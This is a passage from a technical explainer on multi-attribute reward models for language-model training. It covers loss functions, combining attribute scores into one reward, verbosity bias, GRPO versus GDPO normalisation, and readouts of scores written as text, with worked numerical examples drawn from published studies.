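The verbosity prediction for A is too low, so its part of the gradient moves h in the direction of w_verbosity. This changes the helpfulness prediction in proportion to the dot product of w_verbosity and w_helpfulness. If the product is positive, the helpfulness prediction, which was also too low, rises too. If it is negative, the helpfulness prediction falls further below its rating. If it is zero, this change to h does not affect the helpfulness prediction, although the two outputs still share every weight in the layers below.

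Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give a statistical argument that additional attributes help. Each extra set of labels adds information about the shared weights, so the estimates of those weights vary less from one training sample to another. They use this to justify training a preference head alongside attribute heads, but the same reasoning applies to any additional head. The proof assumes that the model can fit every label without bias, so it doesn't account for attributes competing for limited capacity. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues mention possible conflict between the five objectives as a reason to train on helpfulness alone.

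Freezing the backbone prevents the attributes from helping or interfering with each other during training. With h fixed, the summed loss splits into a separate regression for each attribute, so adding an attribute cannot change the predictions for the others. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained the attribute outputs of ArmoRM this way. They took the backbone from an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, saved its hidden states, and fitted the head with an ordinary linear regression solver on a CPU.

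*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model to score peer-review questions on effort, evidence and grounding. Training the backbone instead of freezing it raised mean accuracy only from 72% to 73%, but the dataset had just 572 annotated questions, which is little data for adjusting a 20-billion-parameter backbone. With the backbone frozen, replacing a simple head with a small transformer for each attribute raised accuracy more, from 65% to 72%.

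### What a correlated attribute adds

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so helpfulness explains all but about 11% of the variance in correctness. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and some of it is disagreement between raters. On most responses, the correctness output therefore gives the backbone almost the same training signal as the helpfulness output, and the unweighted loss counts that signal twice. The remaining 11% does matter for pairs such as A and B, where the helpfulness ratings tie and correctness differs.

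The other attributes add even less information about helpfulness. In the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, so the other three add 0.3 percentage points. These three can still be useful to a trainer who wants to control style.

### Variants of the loss

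The simplest variant still uses squared error but predicts only helpfulness. The reward model then has one output, like a Bradley-Terry model, but it learns from ratings and its output is on the same scale as them. The trainer doesn't have to decide how to combine five scores.

A classification head treats each possible rating as a separate class and outputs a probability for each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotators' rating, summed over attributes. If the helpfulness head gives a probability of 0.45 to a rating of 3, response A adds −log 0.45 = 0.80 to the loss. This head can represent a split between 0 and 4 by giving each a probability of 0.5. But the loss ignores the order of the classes, so response A adds the same 0.80 whether the remaining 0.55 is on the neighbouring ratings or on 0. This does not affect the model of Sharma and colleagues,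 whose annotators gave only yes-or-no ratings. Their model takes the more probable answer for each of the three attributes and adds them up, giving a score from 0 to 3.

A third option is to apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each attribute separately:

L = −Σ_k log σ(r_k(winner on k) − r_k(loser on k))

For A and B, the sum has three terms. B scores higher on correctness, A scores higher on complexity and verbosity, and the ties on helpfulness and coherence drop out. A higher verbosity score only means that the response is longer. The loss counts the two-point difference in verbosity the same as the one-point difference in correctness, and each attribute's score has its own arbitrary offset for every prompt. But the loss needs only comparisons, so it suits data such as MultiPref's separate preferences for each attribute. Zhang and colleagues describe a two-output version called ODIN, which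 has one head for quality and one for length and trains both with a pairwise loss.

Trainers can also pool datasets that rate different attributes. ArmoRM learned its 19 outputs from eight such datasets, with a loss that skips the missing ratings:

L = Σ_k m_k (ŝ_k − s_k)²

Here m_k is 1 if the response has a rating on attribute k and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1, so a response with A's ratings would have the labels (0.75, 0.75, 1, 0.5, 0.75) and 14 blanks. They kept separate helpfulness outputs for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback because the judges had followed different rubrics. The HelpSteer outputs were trained on only 35,000 of the roughly 585,000 examples, but the model uses them on every kind of prompt, including those unlike any in HelpSteer.

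### Does a verbosity output keep length out of the helpfulness score?

Nvidia also suggests that predicting several attributes may stop the reward model from favouring length for its own sake. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a model with a separate verbosity output can distinguish verbosity from overall quality. Nvidia's Nemotron report also states that multi-attribute regression is better at separating real helpfulness from length, but it includes no experiment that tests this by removing the verbosity output.

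The loss does not require the model to separate helpfulness from verbosity. Each term compares one prediction with the rating for that attribute, and no term penalises a helpfulness prediction for depending on length. Suppose that h contains just two numbers, one for content and one for length, and that annotators' helpfulness ratings equal content + 0.3 × length, while their verbosity ratings equal length. The best weight rows are then (1, 0.3) for helpfulness and (0, 1) for verbosity. The verbosity output is perfect, but the helpfulness score still rises with length, exactly as it would without a verbosity output. A regression can hold length constant when length is one of its inputs, but here verbosity is an output, so predicting it does not remove the effect of length from the helpfulness score.

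A verbosity output might still help indirectly. With limited data, the backbone could mix length and content in the same features, and training on verbosity labels would help separate them. The helpfulness row could then give length the weight that the helpfulness ratings support. If longer responses are rated higher, that weight will be positive, and a clearer length feature may even make the preference for length easier to learn.

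In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings have a correlation of only 0.085 with response length in characters, so length explains less than 1% of their variance. In a linear fit, an extra 1,000 characters is associated with a rise of 0.10 points in helpfulness, compared with 0.45 points in the original HelpSteer. Training a reward model on the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings alone would therefore do little to make it favour long answers, with or without a verbosity output.

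ArmoRM shows that a verbosity output is not enough when the other labels are less neutral. About three quarters of its training examples come from UltraFeedback and Prometheus, whose ratings an AI judge wrote. Wang and colleagues found that most of its outputs were highly correlated with its verbosity output. They dealt with this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

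r′_k = r_k − λ_k r_verbosity

In ArmoRM, each λ_k is set so that the rank correlation between r′_k and verbosity is zero on UltraFeedback. The verbosity output was useful because it could be subtracted from the other scores, but subtracting it also removes any real tendency of longer answers to be better. ArmoRM is not a full test of Nvidia's argument because its backbone was frozen, so the verbosity labels could not change the features.

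RM-Bench tests this more directly by pairing right and wrong answers in different styles. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate whether the right answer was the detailed one or the concise one. In results that Zhang and colleagues collected, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the least sensitive to style, but its accuracy still fell by 24.9 points, from 81.0% when the right answer was detailed to 56.1% when it was concise. The seven models that they class as single-objective dropped by between 31.0 and 45.9 points. ArmoRM dropped by 32.4 points, no better than the best of those seven, even though, like Nemotron, it has a verbosity output, and it also applies a verbosity penalty. This pattern fits the explanation based on labels, though Nemotron is also far larger than the other models, which could account for some of its lead.

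Zhang and colleagues also trained their own five-attribute model on HelpSteer2 and measured how style affected each output. The table gives the right answer's average score minus the wrong answer's, in normalised units.

| Attribute | Right answer detailed, wrong answer concise | Same style | Right answer concise, wrong answer detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
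| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.07 | −0.28 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.56 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

If style did not affect an output, its three values would be equal. Half the difference between the outer columns estimates the effect of a detailed style, which lowers helpfulness by about 0.19 and correctness by 0.32. This model therefore favours the concise answer on both scores. The verbosity output, which should change most, hardly changes. The model may simply be poor, since the five-attribute baselines that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored at most 52% on RM-Bench, close to guessing.

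Policies trained with Nvidia's reward models give mixed evidence on response length. The HelpSteer2 paper used a five-attribute model but combined only helpfulness, correctness and coherence into the reward, and the average response went from 1,514 characters to 1,497. HelpSteer2-Preference used a single-output preference model, and responses lengthened from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with one algorithm and to 2,200 with another. The number of outputs is only one possible cause of the difference, because the two projects started from different policies and the preference labels may reward length more than the ratings do.

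HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to isolating the effect of the verbosity output by comparing two regression models with the same backbone and ratings. The helpfulness-only model scored higher on RewardBench (93.0% against 92.4%), but the five-attribute model scored higher on the trick questions (85.5% against 84.2%). Neither result measures sensitivity to length. An experiment could settle whether the verbosity output or the ratings reduce the preference for long answers by training both kinds of model on the original HelpSteer and separately on HelpSteer2, then scoring pairs of answers that differ only in length. If the verbosity output is responsible, the five-attribute models should be less sensitive to length than the helpfulness-only models on both datasets. If the ratings are responsible, both kinds of model should favour long answers when trained on the original HelpSteer, but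 largely not when trained on HelpSteer2.

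## Combining several predicted scores into one reward

Training a policy on five predicted scores requires combining them into one. In best-of-n selection, the user gets one response, so the candidates must be ranked. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm multiplies the gradient that makes a response more probable by a single number, which sets the direction and size of the update. Scores from a text-encoded target must also be combined after software converts the string back into numbers.

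Some pairs of responses can be ranked without choosing exact weights. B, with ratings of (3, 4, 4, 1, 1), equals A, with (3, 3, 4, 2, 3), on helpfulness and coherence and beats it on correctness, so B wins under any rule that rewards those three attributes and ignores the other two. But if one response is more correct and the other more coherent, someone has to decide how much correctness a point of coherence is worth, which is a value judgement that ratings of the separate attributes cannot settle.

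Trainers can leave the choice of weights until a response is generated, or choose target ratings instead of weights. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the policy a separate output layer for each objective and trained each layer on its own preference pairs. The user chooses how to weight the layers when generating a response. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues also trained a policy to produce responses with requested ratings, then requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

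### Fixed weights

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. For reinforcement learning, HelpSteer2 used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Response A gets 1.95 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.15 and B gets 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95. Leaving out complexity and verbosity is a choice to give them zero weight. With a weight of v on verbosity, the rewards become 6.15 + 3v and 6.95 + v, so A overtakes B once v exceeds 0.4, which is slightly less than the weight on coherence.

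Nvidia recommends different weights for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which it trained on the same data: 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in the usual order. B still scores higher, by 5.84 to 4.91. But if a rewrite made a response one point more helpful and two points more verbose, the HelpSteer2 formula would raise its reward by 0.65, while the recommended weights would lower it by 0.36.

Wang and colleagues chose weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 because these best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. A RewardBench score computed with them is therefore not an independent test. Chance alone is unlikely to have inflated the score much. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so the tuning adjusted two numbers against 2,985 comparisons, and the sampling error at 90% accuracy is about half a percentage point. The larger risk is that the weights fit features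 of RewardBench that other prompts do not share, such as its formatting artefacts. A benchmark not used for the tuning gives a fairer estimate.

Fixed weights also remove one difference between vector and scalar targets. Each attribute score is a linear function of the hidden state h, so their weighted sum is too:

reward = (0.65 w_helpfulness + 0.8 w_correctness + 0.45 w_coherence)·h + constant

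The weighted sum has the same form as a single-output head. But the vector model learned its features from different labels, and the trainer can change the weights in the sum without retraining the model.

### Spread matters as much as weight

Equal weights do not give attributes equal influence when their scores vary by different amounts. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence ratings 0.65. If a trainer adds the two, helpfulness accounts for about 71% of the variance of the total, with the covariance term split equally between them. Coherence would need about 1.96 times the weight of helpfulness to have the same influence.

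With the HelpSteer2 weights, a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute's score raises the reward by 0.83 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence. Coherence therefore accounts for only 14% of the combined effect, although it has 24% of the nominal weight. Its influence on the actual reward is probably smaller still, because the formula uses predicted scores, which vary least for attributes that are hard to predict.

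Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean reward of the HelpSteer2 responses from each total reward and divided the result by the standard deviation. This puts the total on a convenient scale but doesn't change the relative weights of the attributes, because it happens after the attribute scores are summed.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

The ArmoRM paper argues that any fixed set of weights is too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer, and much less when a student asks for help with mathematics. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the gate, to set the weights for each prompt.

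The backbone and the 19 attribute outputs are frozen before the gate is trained. The gate takes the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the backbone already computes when it processes the prompt and response. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units turn this vector into 19 numbers, and a softmax turns those into positive weights that sum to 1. Because the gate's input stops at the end of the prompt, both responses get the same weights, so the gate cannot favour a response by giving more weight to whatever that response does well.

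The final score is

R = Σ_k g_k r′_k

where g_k is the gate's weight for attribute k and r′_k is the attribute score after ArmoRM's verbosity correction, which subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score. The gate could not make this correction itself, since a softmax never produces a negative weight.

Suppose the gate gives helpfulness, correctness and coherence weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. On ArmoRM's scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.800 and B scores 0.925 before the correction. If the correction subtracts 0.2 times verbosity from each attribute, A drops by 0.15 to 0.650 and B drops by 0.05 to 0.875.

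The gate learns from preference pairs, through a Bradley-Terry loss with an extra multiplier β:

L = −log σ(β(R_preferred − R_rejected))

The multiplier β is needed because weighted averages of scores between 0 and 1 differ very little. A gap of 0.03 gives a preference probability of only 0.51 without β, but 0.95 with β at its starting value of 100. Training adjusts β and the gate together, and needed only one GPU.

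This moves the value judgement from the trainer to whoever labelled the pairs. The gate's ten datasets contain about a million pairs. More than half come from UltraFeedback and a Prometheus dataset, so the preferences of AI judges largely determine the weights.

The weights are also hard to interpret as priorities. The model card for RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1* gives the final coefficients for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The three largest in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. The loss trains the gate only to predict preferences, so the gate can use any output that helps, even one whose label is irrelevant to the prompt.

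A gate also makes a reward model harder to analyze, because the direction in the hidden state that determines the reward changes with the prompt instead of staying the same as it does with fixed weights. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the inside of reward models, uses the average of ArmoRM's 19 rows as an approximation in overall analyses.

ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench than the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. But Wang and colleagues did not report a score for the same 19 outputs combined with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate and how much from the attribute scores.

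Dorka uses the same kind of gate to combine predicted distributions, taking a weighted average over the attributes at each quantile. This keeps disagreement between raters but can hide disagreement between attributes. For example, if everyone gives a response 1 on one attribute and 0 on another, equal weights produce 0.5 at every quantile. Dorka then turns the combined distribution into one number by averaging −e^(−λr) over the rewards r, which penalises low rewards more than it credits high ones. With λ = 5, a response certain to get 0.5 scores −0.08, while a response with an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 scores −0.19.

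### Normalising before or after the sum

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training promotes or discourages the response.

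With several attributes, trainers usually add up the scores first and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose two responses each score 0 or 1 on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first fails both. If the second passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

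GDPO normalises each attribute's score within the group, then adds the results. Passing one test now gives advantages of ±0.71, and passing both gives ±1.41. A second normalisation over the batch of prompts stops the advantages from growing with the number of attributes.

With the HelpSteer2 weights, normalising the total gives A and B advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Only correctness differs between them, so normalising each attribute first gives −0.57 and 0.57 before the batch step. If B were also one point more helpful, normalising the total would still give ±0.71, while normalising each attribute first would give ±1.03.

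Normalising each attribute separately also removes the effect of unequal spreads. In a group of two, any difference on an attribute becomes the same size, so B's one-point lead in correctness counts as much as A's two-point lead in verbosity. The verbosity weight needed to reverse their order rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The drawback is that normalisation also enlarges trivial differences. If a reward model predicts coherence scores of 3.61 and 3.64, the gap becomes as large as any other, even though it may be pure prediction error.

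Liu and colleagues did not test this, since their rewards came from automatic, mostly pass-or-fail checks of properties such as correctness, format and length. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and it produced the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the size of the gaps, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

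They also trained models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, another 1.5-billion-parameter model had 29.8% accuracy before training and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of responses. Training with GDPO left accuracy at 29.4% and reduced the share of responses over the limit to 6.5%, so answers became much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. With GRPO, the figures were 23.1% and 10.8%. A 4-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy, falling from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO.

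### Conditions and priorities

Changing the weights does not always change the policy as intended. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers barely changed. The policy still learned to stay under the limit first, because that was much easier than solving the problem. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

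With GDPO, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same condition reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers were overlong.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, object to weighted sums more generally, because enough of a minor quality can make up for the loss of an essential one. The HelpSteer2 formula allows this. A response rated 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence gets 6.15, while a more correct but less coherent response rated 3, 4 and 2 gets 6.05.

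An alternative is to rank the objectives, for example with correctness first and conciseness last, and train a specialist model for each. The main policy generates a response, software finds the first objective on which the response falls short, and training moves the policy towards the specialist for that objective. A further step removes the parts of this update that conflict with higher-ranked specialists. With four specialists and a model of about 30 billion parameters, the policy kept roughly 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness, against about 57% for the next best method. The comparison included GDPO with correctness weighted up to 25 times as heavily as the other rewards. The trainer still has to choose the order and must train the specialists before the main policy.

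### Predicting which attributes will conflict

If two attributes improve together, their exact weights hardly matter. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether a trainer can predict which attributes will do so. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other attributes and measured two things before training. The first was the conflict rate, which is the share of response pairs, excluding ties, on which the two attributes favour different responses. The second was the correlation between ArmoRM's scores for the two attributes on responses from the starting policy. They then trained policies at several weightings and checked whether both scores rose.

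| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.981 | 0.027 | all |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.911 | 0.067 | all |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.095 | 0.202 | two of five |
| Verbosity (longer) | HelpSteer | −0.162 | 0.226 | only with 90% on helpfulness |
| Verbosity (shorter) | HelpSteer | 0.162 | 0.774 | none |
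| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.854 | 0.181 | none |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.879 | 0.164 | none |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.810 | 0.192 | none |

The measurements predicted the HelpSteer results well and the UltraFeedback results badly. Much of the failure came from the output of the policies trained on UltraFeedback, which produced up to about 970 words per response and nearly always repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated responses again with limits on repetition, average length fell by 59% and both attribute scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while the HelpSteer scores hardly changed.

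Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback follow response length more closely than the human ratings in HelpSteer do, and that this contributed to the problem. But the two sets of experiments also used different base models and one training run per setting, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

### When the total rises and an attribute falls

Measurements before training also cannot show how the policy's own responses will change. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied runs in which some attributes improved while another got worse. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine existing methods of combining objectives and one of their own. They counted interference when one objective improved while another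 fell from its peak by more than both noise and 15% of its range.

This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3-1.7B with the plain weighted sum. The starting model therefore mattered at least as much as the combining rule.

Accuracy can also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, so Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three rewards. Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak instead of 0.141, so most of the drop in the three-reward run came from training on the objectives together.

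Their explanation starts from a single small training step, which makes responses with a high total more probable. For step size η, the average score on attribute m changes by approximately

change in r_m ≈ η × Cov(r_m, total)

The covariance is taken over the policy's current responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. An attribute rises if responses with a higher total also tend to score higher on it. For a weighted sum with weights λ_j,

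Cov(r_m, total) = Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

Suppose that correctness has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the policy's responses, brevity has 0.5, and their correlation is −0.6. Their covariance is then −0.06. With equal weights, correctness has a covariance of 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02 with the total, so it falls, while brevity has 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 and rises. The average total still goes up. Correctness rises only if its weight is more than 1.5 times that of brevity. An attribute with a wide spread can therefore push another attribute down as well as dominate the total.

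The formula explained some declines better than others. On an instruction-following dataset, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 lower while constraint-following rose by 0.19. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though there were almost no negative covariances. The formula covers only one step at a time, so it can't be used to predict the result of many steps.

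Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever a running average of a similar covariance drops below a target. At the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER increased the weight on accuracy at every step, up to 74% of the total weight. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving accuracy more weight. COVER also failed to prevent the most extreme case, in which summaries on a summarisation dataset shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness to the source rose, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

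## Writing the scores as text

The rules for combining attributes need a number for each one, and a language model can supply those numbers by writing them out. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, October 2023), the Nvidia project that came before HelpSteer, trained a 43-billion-parameter model to do this. The labels came from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations with ratings on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven of these, converted each rating from a decimal between 0 and 1 to an integer from 0 to 9, and joined them into a string that starts as follows and continues in the same format for the other four:

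`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`

The model reads the prompt and the response, then learns to continue with this string. If v_t is the token at position t, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log P(v_t | prompt, response, v_1, …, v_(t−1))

The model is trained with the ordinary language-model loss, applied only to the tokens of the score string. The attribute names and punctuation are the same in every example, so the model soon learns to predict them and they add almost nothing to the loss. For response A, nearly all the loss then comes from the five digits 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3. If the model gives the correct digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, their loss is 0.69 + 0.36 + 0.22 + 0.92 + 0.92 = 3.11.

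Dong and colleagues used the trained model to label data for a policy, including 348,600 conversations that had no attribute ratings. Replacing the human ratings on the original data with the model's predictions raised the policy's score from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's, with GPT-4 as the judge on 80 prompts. They attribute the gain to the predictions smoothing out differences between strict and lenient annotators.

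### Each score depends on the ones before it

The model predicts the correctness digit after it has already written the helpfulness digit. The probability of the whole string is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(string) = P(helpfulness) × P(correctness | helpfulness) × P(coherence | helpfulness, correctness) × …

When a model writes its scores as a string, a wrong helpfulness score can change the correctness score that follows. A linear head avoids this when the model is in use because it computes all its scores at once from the same hidden state. Suppose the model gives a response a helpfulness of 3 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, and its expected correctness score is 3.2 after writing 3 and 2.1 after writing 2. Its overall expected correctness is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 2.76. But if it writes the more likely helpfulness score, 3, the expected correctness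 becomes 3.2. If the annotators would have given a helpfulness of 2, both scores are now too high.

Training may encourage the model to rely on earlier digits when it predicts later ones, because the earlier digits in a training example are the annotators' ratings. Helpfulness and correctness are so strongly correlated in HelpSteer2 that a model can predict most correctness ratings from the helpfulness digit alone, without checking any facts. When the model scores a new response, however, the helpfulness digit is only its own estimate.

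The same dependence can also help if later scores build on the early ones. Do, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring*, trained a small language model, T5, to write up to eleven scores for a school essay, with narrow traits such as voice and style first and the overall score last. Agreement with human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, averaged 0.695, compared with 0.686 when the order was reversed and 0.683 for eleven separate models that each wrote one score. Agreement on the overall score rose more, from 0.739 when it came first to 0.754 when it came last. These differences are small, and the averages varied by about 0.02 between test splits, so the order probably matters only a little on this task. SteerLM's string puts the general quality score first, which is the order that did slightly worse.

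The order of the criteria also affects judges that have not been trained on one fixed order. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order in prompts that asked for several scores at once, the scores shifted (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*). *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a related effect by putting a random earlier score in the judge's prompt, and concluded that such scores make the new one less independent.

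### Cross-entropy ignores distance

Like the loss of a classification head, the token-by-token loss (cross-entropy) depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the true label is 3. One model gives 3 a probability of 0.35, 4 a probability of 0.40 and 2 a probability of 0.25. Another gives 0.35 to 3 and 0.65 to 0. Both have a loss of −log 0.35 = 1.05, but their mean predictions are 3.15 and 1.05, with squared errors of 0.02 and 3.80.

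The gradient also doesn't depend on how far a wrong score is from the correct one. The output layer gives each token a raw value, or logit, then converts the logits to probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit is that token's probability. For the second model, the gradient for the token 0 is therefore 0.65, and the gradient for 4 would be the same if the 0.65 were on 4 instead. In either case, training lowers the wrong token's logit.

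None of this would matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match how often annotators give each rating, and a distribution that matches those frequencies also has the right mean. The problem comes from how an imperfect model's errors are spread.

### From token probabilities to one number

The policy's training needs one number per attribute, so the trainer has to choose a readout. Greedy decoding takes the most probable digit, which is the mode of the distribution. Sampling draws a digit at random according to the probabilities. The mean is calculated without writing any digit at all:

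ŝ = Σ_k k × p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of the token for the number k.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a keyboard review for which a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. If those probabilities are right, the readouts compare as follows.

| Readout | Prediction | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
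|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (mode) | 5 | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| One random sample | 1, 3 or 5 | 34% | 1.80 | 5.52 |
| Median | 3 | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mean minimizes expected squared error, which is also why a regression head learns to predict the mean rating. The error that remains is the variance of the ratings, here 2.76. Greedy decoding adds (5 − 3.2)² = 3.24 to this, and a random sample adds another 2.76 because the sample varies as well as the rating. Greedy decoding is best only when the goal is to match the rating exactly, which is rarely necessary for a reward model.

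The mean also separates responses that greedy decoding scores the same. Suppose a model gives both A and B a 0.6 probability of a 3 for helpfulness. For A, it gives a 2 a probability of 0.3 and a 4 a probability of 0.1, and for B these two probabilities are swapped. Greedy decoding writes 3 for both, but the mean is 2.8 for A and 3.2 for B, so B ranks higher, as it did with the annotators.

Lukasik and colleagues call their method regression-aware inference, or RAIL. It chooses whichever prediction v has the lowest expected loss under the model's own distribution:

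ŝ = argmin_v Σ_k p(k) × loss(k, v)

The answer is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. RAIL needs no training. When there are too many possible values to list, it estimates the mean from samples.

Lukasik and colleagues found modest gains when they tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 on a benchmark for rating how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5. Using the mean of 16 samples instead of greedy decoding reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. Ranking improved more. On a measure of how well the scores order the sentence pairs, where 1 is perfect, the largest model rose from 0.905 to 0.961, probably because averages produce fewer ties. The reduction in error was smaller for larger models, in some cases because they put most of the probability on one value, so the mode and the mean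 were close together.

### Training on the mean

A better readout cannot fully correct a distribution that was fitted imperfectly with cross-entropy. Suppose that 55% of annotators rate a response 0 and 45% rate it 4, but the model predicts 45% and 55%. Its expected cross-entropy is only 0.02 above the minimum. The true mean is 1.8. Greedy decoding returns 4, a squared error of 4.84, while the mean readout returns 2.2, a squared error of 0.16. If the same two tokens stood for 0 and 1, the excess cross-entropy would still be 0.02, but the squared error of the mean readout would be 0.01. In *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, on a scale from 0 to N, the mean readout can have a squared error of (N/4)² × ε or more even when the excess cross-entropy is at most ε.

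Their remedy, RAFT, is to train on the squared error of the mean itself:

L = (Σ_k k × p(k) − s)²

where s is the annotators' rating. For a score string, a trainer could add up this loss over the positions of the digits. Its gradient for the logit of digit k is 2(ŝ − s) × p(k) × (k − ŝ), which does depend on distance. In the earlier example with a label of 3, the model that put 0.65 on 0 now gets a strong push of 2.66 away from 0 and towards 3. The model whose mean was already 3.15 gets a push of only 0.10 away from 4. It also gets a push of 0.09 towards 2, which is a wrong answer but helps to bring the mean down to 3.

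Lukasik and colleagues compared RAFT with cross-entropy training and with a regression head, using Google's Gemma-2 models. On three of the four datasets, the model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review. The fourth is the sentence-similarity benchmark. The table gives the root mean squared error for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, greedy | Cross-entropy, mean | Regression head | RAFT |
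|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless products | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Personal care | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Music | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement on the reviews comes from replacing cross-entropy with squared error, and the regression head achieves nearly all of that improvement too. RAFT usually beats the head by 0.01 to 0.03, but with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the head did better on music reviews, at 0.47 against RAFT's 0.49.

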